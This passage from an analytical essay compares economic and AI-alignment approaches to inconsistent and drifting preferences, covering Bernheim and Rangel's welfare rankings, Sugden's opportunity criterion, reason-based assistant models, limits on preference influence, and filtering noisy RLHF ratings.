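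To get a single answer, purifiers have to assume that a perfectly consistent chooser exists inside Joe, behind his faulty attention and willpower. Infante and colleagues call this chooser the inner rational agent and say that psychology gives no reason to believe in it. The same problem affects a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor takes the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions, estimates how far they depart from the standard theory of choice under risk, and removes the departures. Patients typically depart from the theory by caring more about the step from a 99% chance to certainty than about the step from 10% to 11%. But a patient who feels that way still understands the odds, so removing the departure doesn't correct a misunderstanding.

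*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well she reasons. This avoids the dubious psychology, but a student could make her attitudes fit together by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12. Infante and colleagues suggest a humbler goal, regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a worker with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where he really lives. A doctor could tidy up a patient's answers in the same way.

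For a purifier, drift would be a change in the corrected preference. Suppose a woman would sell a mug for $7.12 in January and $5 in June, but values it at $3.12 in both months when she chooses between the mug and money. If the selling prices contain the mistake, her preference hasn't changed and she has only become less reluctant to part with things. If the selling prices are correct, her preference has fallen by about 30%. The purifier has to decide which answers were mistaken before measuring the drift.

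### Keeping what no context reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid that decision by looking only at choices. They describe each choice by the options on offer and by its ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation, such as the order of items on a page, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the value of the options. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

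Suppose the woman with the streaming service ranks documentaries, comedies and horror films differently depending on whether the page shows reviews or clips first.

| | After reviews | After clips | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Documentary, comedy, horror | Comedy, documentary, horror | Documentary above horror; comedy above horror |
| December | Documentary, comedy, horror | Comedy, horror, documentary | Comedy above horror |

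In January both documentaries and comedies rank above horror, but neither ranks above the other, so the ranking is incomplete. A planner could say that swapping a horror film for a comedy would improve her evening, but not whether swapping a comedy for a documentary would.

In Bernheim and Rangel's example of three options, a person's choices conflict even though the context stays the same. She picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. She never takes b when she could have a, or c when she could have b, so a ranks above b and b above c. She has chosen each of a and c when the other was available, so those two stay unranked. Ordinary preferences would require a to rank above c. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings never form a cycle, so a planner who follows them can't become a money pump. They also prove that no other rule of this kind gives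 more rankings without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

Because the rule is so cautious, it may rank very few options. Imagine a student who would pay at most $16 for a keyboard after thinking about a low number and $56 after a high one, like the average students in Ariely and colleagues' experiment. The rule ranks the keyboard above $15 and below $57 but doesn't rank it against $30. If slider values count as choices, the rule would leave the two bets unranked for at least 118 of Loomes and Pogrebna's 184 participants. Noise adds to the problem, because a single careless pick is enough to violate the "never" condition. A researcher could relax the rule and require only that the woman pick one option more than half the time in every context, but Bernheim and Rangel's proofs wouldn't automatically apply to the relaxed rule.

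Leaving out some contexts lets us rank more options, so it matters which contexts we count. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out those where a person misunderstands her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of traffic, but we shouldn't infer that they wanted to. Neither the reviews nor the clips mislead the woman about what is on offer, so both pages would count. Asking her which page she trusts wouldn't tell us which one to favor, because her answer would be another choice made in another context, and Bernheim and Rangel see no reason based on choice alone to give it special authority.

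Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for starting instead with a model of how people choose inconsistently. This approach could rank more options, but the rankings would depend on having the right model, and several models often fit the same choices.

Bernheim and Rangel count the time of a choice as an ancillary condition, so if researchers pooled January's and December's choices, every change of mind would show up as a missing ranking. To look for drift, they would have to work out a separate ranking for each date. In the table, the woman's ranking of documentaries above horror has disappeared by December, so the robust part of her preferences has changed.

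Researchers can measure this if they test the same contexts at both dates. Adding contexts can only remove rankings, so a service that tried out five new page designs in December might seem to have made its users less sure of what they like. The measure can also miss drift. In the earlier steering example, 5 points of drift took the woman's documentary share to 75% after reviews and 45% after clips, but documentaries would stay unranked against everything else even under the relaxed rule. A full reversal on every kind of page would be much better evidence of a changed preference than a rise in one average, but it would also be rare.

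### Counting options instead of preferences

In 2004 Robert Sugden proposed dropping preferences from the standard. His opportunity criterion is based on people's freedom to get whatever they might want to choose. In its simplest form, it ranks a set of options above any smaller set it contains, whether or not the person would choose consistently from either.

Purifiers usually imagine advising a benevolent planner. Infante and colleagues would rather address citizens directly, who may know that the cafeteria's display affects their choices and still want the cafeteria to respect those choices. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's later book, Collins describes the larger aim as replacing utilitarianism with contractarianism. Economists would then ask what each person could agree to for their own benefit, instead of adding up how well off everyone is.

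More options don't always help, though. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. The simple criterion still favours the shop with thirty flavours. It also allows steering. The streaming service offers the same films whether reviews or clips come first, so the 18 extra documentaries in every 100 choices don't count against it. Sugden could reply that the woman was free to pick a comedy every time, which is a fair answer if the comedies are on the same page but a weak one if they are forty pages down.

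Thoma (2021) doubts that economists need to give up on preferences. She argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can withstand Sugden's criticisms, provided economists rethink why they want to avoid paternalism.

On Sugden's view, we should monitor the woman's range of options, and nobody has to measure how much her preferences drift. A service might count how many films she can reach within three clicks, and find that the number has dropped from 600 to 200 as its recommendations became more personal. The count doesn't depend on anything she says, so noise and framing can't distort it. Somebody still has to decide whether to use three clicks or five, and the count can't show whether she would have wanted any of the 400 missing films.

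### The reasons behind a preference

An AI assistant also has to decide what to do for a person in situations she has never faced. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. A preference records that a person ranks one option above another but not why, and without the reasons an assistant can't tell how the ranking should apply in a new situation.

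They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value she cares about, such as how much she would learn. She then commensurates those values, or weighs them against each other, and finally decides. Suppose the streaming user scores documentaries 8 for learning and 3 for relaxation, and comedies 3 and 7. If reviews lead her to put 60% of the weight on learning and the rest on relaxation, documentaries win by 6.0 to 4.6. If clips lead her to put 30% on learning, comedies win by 5.8 to 4.5. Her opinion of each kind of film is the same in both cases.

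Sometimes the second stage fails. A person who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find no way to weigh the two, though standard models would still assign her a ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of maximizing its user's preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume that what the user wanted in one setting carries over to another. It helps her understand a hard choice without making it for her, and it refuses to harm other people on her behalf. It lets her values change through reflection, experiment or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that RLHF already works a little like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

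But judgments about a standard can be as unstable as preferences. The rater who scored two similar requests about a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 had been asked to judge harm, not her own preferences. Public standards do have the advantage that people can write them down, argue about them and correct them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards, but the negotiation may itself rely on preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which also bases AI's conduct on what people would agree to, assumes that a good agreement maximizes mutual benefit, and defines benefit by people's preferences or welfare. It mentions other possibilities, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

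If reasons come first, drift is a change in the reasons a person endorses. Suppose the woman stops watching documentaries because she has found out that her favourite series faked its scenes. She still values learning and has only corrected a belief. If she stops because learning no longer matters to her, her values have changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the second kind of change is harder for an assistant, because her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones. They don't claim to know how to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones.

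Such a change is hard to measure because people readily give reasons for choices they never made, and the most consistent participants in the kidney study misreported how many facts they used. Researchers could instead look for its effects elsewhere. If learning really matters less to the woman, she should also lose interest in museums and popular science books, and on both kinds of page she should care less whether a film will teach her anything. A change that appears only on the streaming service more likely came from the service.

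### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran agree that preferences are a poor fixed target, but their Constructive Alignment proposal focuses on the process that produces them. They assume that every system will affect what its users want, so the aim should be to keep that influence within acceptable limits. They propose five limits, one of which is a cap on influence.

| Limit | What it asks of the system | What designers must settle first |
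|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set a person's immediate wants against her goals and values | How to divide her preferences into layers |
| Reflective endorsement | Don't lead her somewhere she will regret | When to ask her, and how |
| Bounded influence | Don't change her too much or too fast | What to compare her with |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't add to factual errors that shape her preferences | Which evidence to trust |
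| Empowerment | Keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants | How to measure her control over her future |

Reflective endorsement is weak by itself, because the person judges the outcome with whatever preferences she has at the end. Bob would pass, since after his conversion he is glad to have seen the conspiracy theories. Epistemic integrity would rule out his conversion if the theories were false, and it would allow Diana's exercise. Kanwal and Tran's limits can therefore distinguish between two people with identical scores. They would work less well if the system had got Bob hooked on slot machines without telling him anything untrue. The cap on influence might prevent that, but a strict enough cap might also stop Diana's trainer.

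The proposal also brings back something close to a true preference. Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences as a hidden state that the system must infer from her behaviour, and want it to improve her "true experienced well-being", which they admit nobody can observe directly. By their own account, elicitation helps form preferences, so inferring the state may alter it. They present the framework as a starting point and list most of the decisions in the table's last column as open questions. Choosing what to compare the system with is especially difficult. They suggest that an educational system might have to do as well as a human tutor, rather than only as well as leaving students alone, and concede that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline for someone with an addiction.

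Drift could then mean a change in how a person forms her preferences, even if her average choice stays the same. Suppose a service shows reviews first on a random half of its pages and clips first on the other half. In January the woman picks documentaries 70% of the time after reviews and 40% after clips. In December she picks them 80% of the time after reviews and 30% after clips. Her overall share is 55% in both months, but the gap between the two kinds of page has grown from 30 points to 50, so her choices now depend more on the presentation.

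A service could measure this, though not quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change in one person, it would need about 160 independent choices on each kind of page in each period, or 640 in all. Pooling many users' choices would be faster and would show whether people in general were becoming easier to steer.

### Sorting the answers before using them

Developers who have to train a chatbot now may want a more modest approach. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude, down-weight or re-elicit doubtful ratings before training, but they wouldn't discard every rating that varies. They would treat a rater's preference for one answer over another in 75% of contexts as weak but worth learning from.

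Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a good model of noise, one that estimates how erratic each rater is, could not do all this automatically, because it would blur cases that need different treatment, such as a rater with no opinion and a rater whose opinion depends on the wording. They also acknowledge that their own tests would miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", since that rater would look perfectly consistent while judging something the developer never asked about. Nobody has yet shown that filtering ratings this way produces a better reward model.

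For anyone studying drift, the greater worry is that the filter will remove it. Suppose one rater scores the same answer 80 in each of ten weeks, changes her mind, and scores it 40 in each of the next ten. Another gives ten 80s and ten 40s in random order. For each rater, 100 of the 190 possible pairs of ratings disagree, so a test that ignores dates will reject both as equally unreliable. A test that uses the order of the ratings can distinguish them, because across the 19 week-to-week comparisons the first rater's score changes once and the second's changes about ten times.

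These developers would count a change in answers between dates as drift only if the answers were consistent within each date. They could measure it by repeating questions on neighbouring days and again months later. If they improved a badly worded question partway through, they would have to keep giving the old version to a random group of raters for a while.
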